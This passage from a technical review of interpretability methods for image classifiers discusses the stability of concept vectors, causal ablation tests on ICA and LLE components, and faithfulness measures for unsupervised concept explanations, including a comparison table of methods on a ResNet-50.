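Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, propose a measure of repeatability for concept vectors learned with labels. They train the vector for a concept several times with different starting points and training samples, and compute

stability = separability × consistency.

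Separability is the average F1 score, which measures how accurately the vectors tell the concept from other concepts. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from different runs. Stability is the product of the two, so a concept with an F1 score of 0.9 but a consistency of 0.3 would have a stability of only 0.27. In experiments on convolutional networks, aggregating the activations into fewer dimensions could make the vectors more stable.

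The idea carries over to ICA if one first pairs up the components from different runs. The runs can use new random starts, new photographs, or a network retrained from scratch, which shows whether a component is an accident of one training run. It is best to repeat the comparison with labels in each run as well. A match with "wheel" on held-out images in 19 of 20 runs is much more convincing than the best match from a single run.

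The LLE runs should use different samples and values of *k*. Individual coordinates may rotate between runs, so it makes more sense to compare how well all the coordinates together predict the concept.

### Does the network use the component?

Freiesleben argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It has to be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it has to affect what the network can do with the concept. All the scores discussed so far concern only the first condition.

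The second condition calls for an intervention. To remove an ICA component, one changes the activation vector to

**a**′ = **a** − (*y*ᵢ − *y*₀)**d**ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is the component's current value, **d**ᵢ its writing direction and *y*₀ the value it has when the concept is absent. One then runs the rest of the network. If the component is a wheel detector that the network uses, removing it should lower the scores for cars and bicycles more than those for dogs. Changes of the same length in random directions are a necessary control, because any large disturbance can reduce accuracy. When Dey and colleagues removed principal components from AlexNet, the loss of accuracy showed that the network used those directions, but not that they corresponded to concepts.

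A small effect from removing a component is harder to interpret. Freiesleben cites a 2018 follow-up to Bau and colleagues' work, in which removing channels had little effect on overall performance and reduced performance on individual classes by about 8% on average. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the channels don't represent their concepts. But in ResNet, up to 37 channels match "airplane", so removing one can leave 36 others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this kind of redundancy as a general problem for causal tests. For example, if an output depends on the larger of two components and both are high, removing either one changes nothing, although the network uses both. Removing all the matching components together would be a better test.

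A large effect from deleting a component can also mislead. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give two reasons to distrust deletion. Setting a component to zero may leave some of the concept in place or disturb other concepts. It can also produce activations that no real image would cause, and the network's response to them may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Replacing the component's value with one from another real image reduces the second risk, but the new combination of values may still be unrealistic.

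Changing the image as well gives stronger evidence. A researcher could edit the wheels out of a photograph of a car, record how much the car score falls, then restore only the wheel component to its original value inside the network. If the score recovers, the component carries much of the information about wheels. This also works when the wheels affect several components, since the researcher can restore them one at a time or in groups.

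LLE coordinates have no writing direction, so the closest equivalent to editing along one is probably to replace an activation vector with that of a nearby real patch whose coordinate has the desired value. The two patches will also differ in other ways, so isolating the coordinate's effect would take many such pairs, along with pairs that have equal values on the coordinate.

### How faithful concept explanations are

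Kumar and Ahuja also tested whether the concepts from existing unsupervised methods can account for a network's predictions. Each method provides concept values *y*ᵢ and an importance α꜀ᵢ for each concept and class. They add these up to predict the score of class *c*,

score꜀ = Σᵢ α꜀ᵢ *y*ᵢ,

and convert the scores into probabilities. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences from the network's real probabilities, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means none.

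They first tested their measure and two earlier ones on explanations whose quality they knew. One earlier measure still gave a perfect score after they randomised the importances, because it never used them. One of the two versions of the other earlier measure gave completely random concepts a higher faithfulness score than the network's own final layer. Only the new measure gave worse scores as the explanation became more random.

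They then applied it to a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs into 101 categories, with five concepts (or subspaces) per class:

| Method | Same top class as the network | Error in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| Random concepts | 1.3% | 0.883 |
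| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

MCD and HU-MCD describe concepts as subspaces instead of single directions, and CDISCO uses singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. However, CRAFT usually picks the same class as the network, even though it has nearly the same error as random concepts. This suggests that its importance scores are on the wrong scale for a simple sum, which is a different fault from finding the wrong concepts.

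The comparison didn't include ICA or LLE, but ICA could get a perfect score on this test without finding any concepts. The final layer computes **w**꜀ · **a** + *b*꜀ for class *c*. If ICA keeps every component, then **a** = **m** + Σ *y*ᵢ**d**ᵢ exactly, and setting α꜀ᵢ = **w**꜀ · **d**ᵢ reproduces every class score, apart from a constant for each class. A random rotation would do equally well. The test is informative only when the researcher keeps just a few components, and even then it doesn't show whether their names are right. It also applies only to the final layer, because earlier layers don't affect the output linearly.

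### When a component matches nothing

A component may match no label because the method failed. FastICA may not have converged, the neighbourhoods in LLE may have been too large, or the component may mix two correlated concepts. The method may also have worked and found a property that the network uses but people have no word for, or at least none in the label set.

Freiesleben takes the second possibility seriously. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, and he suspects that there are far more useful properties than human concepts. His main evidence is adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to see that can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon. Research on these suggests that networks rely partly on fine textures that help predict the class but that people don't use. Räz similarly allows for "non-conceptual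 content", which includes failures to represent anything and patterns that people can't understand.

A classifier trained with labels can help tell the two readings apart. If it can detect "wheel" from the activations but no component matches "wheel", the activations contain the information and the decomposition has missed it, split it up or mixed it with something else. If the classifier fails too, the layer may not encode the concept in a form the classifier can use, or the labels may be poor. Neither result shows what the unmatched components are. Running the same method on synthetic images with known factors also helps, because if it misses factors it should find, there is less reason to trust the strange components it returns.

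A component is a good candidate for an unnamed property if it recurs in new samples, is absent from an untrained network and changes the output when altered. Agreement between methods is some further evidence. Räz recommends combining methods with different weaknesses, such as synthetic images that activate a unit and classifiers trained on labelled examples. ICA and PCA would be a poor pair because ICA usually starts from PCA's output and both use the same sample of images.

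People may eventually find a description for such a component, as Olah and colleagues did for InceptionV1's detectors of sharp detail next to blur. Even if nobody can describe it, people may still be able to sort new images by it, as in the experiments by Colin and colleagues. If they can't, the component may be responding to a texture too fine for people to notice. Researchers could test this by changing that texture in the images and checking whether the component's activation changes.
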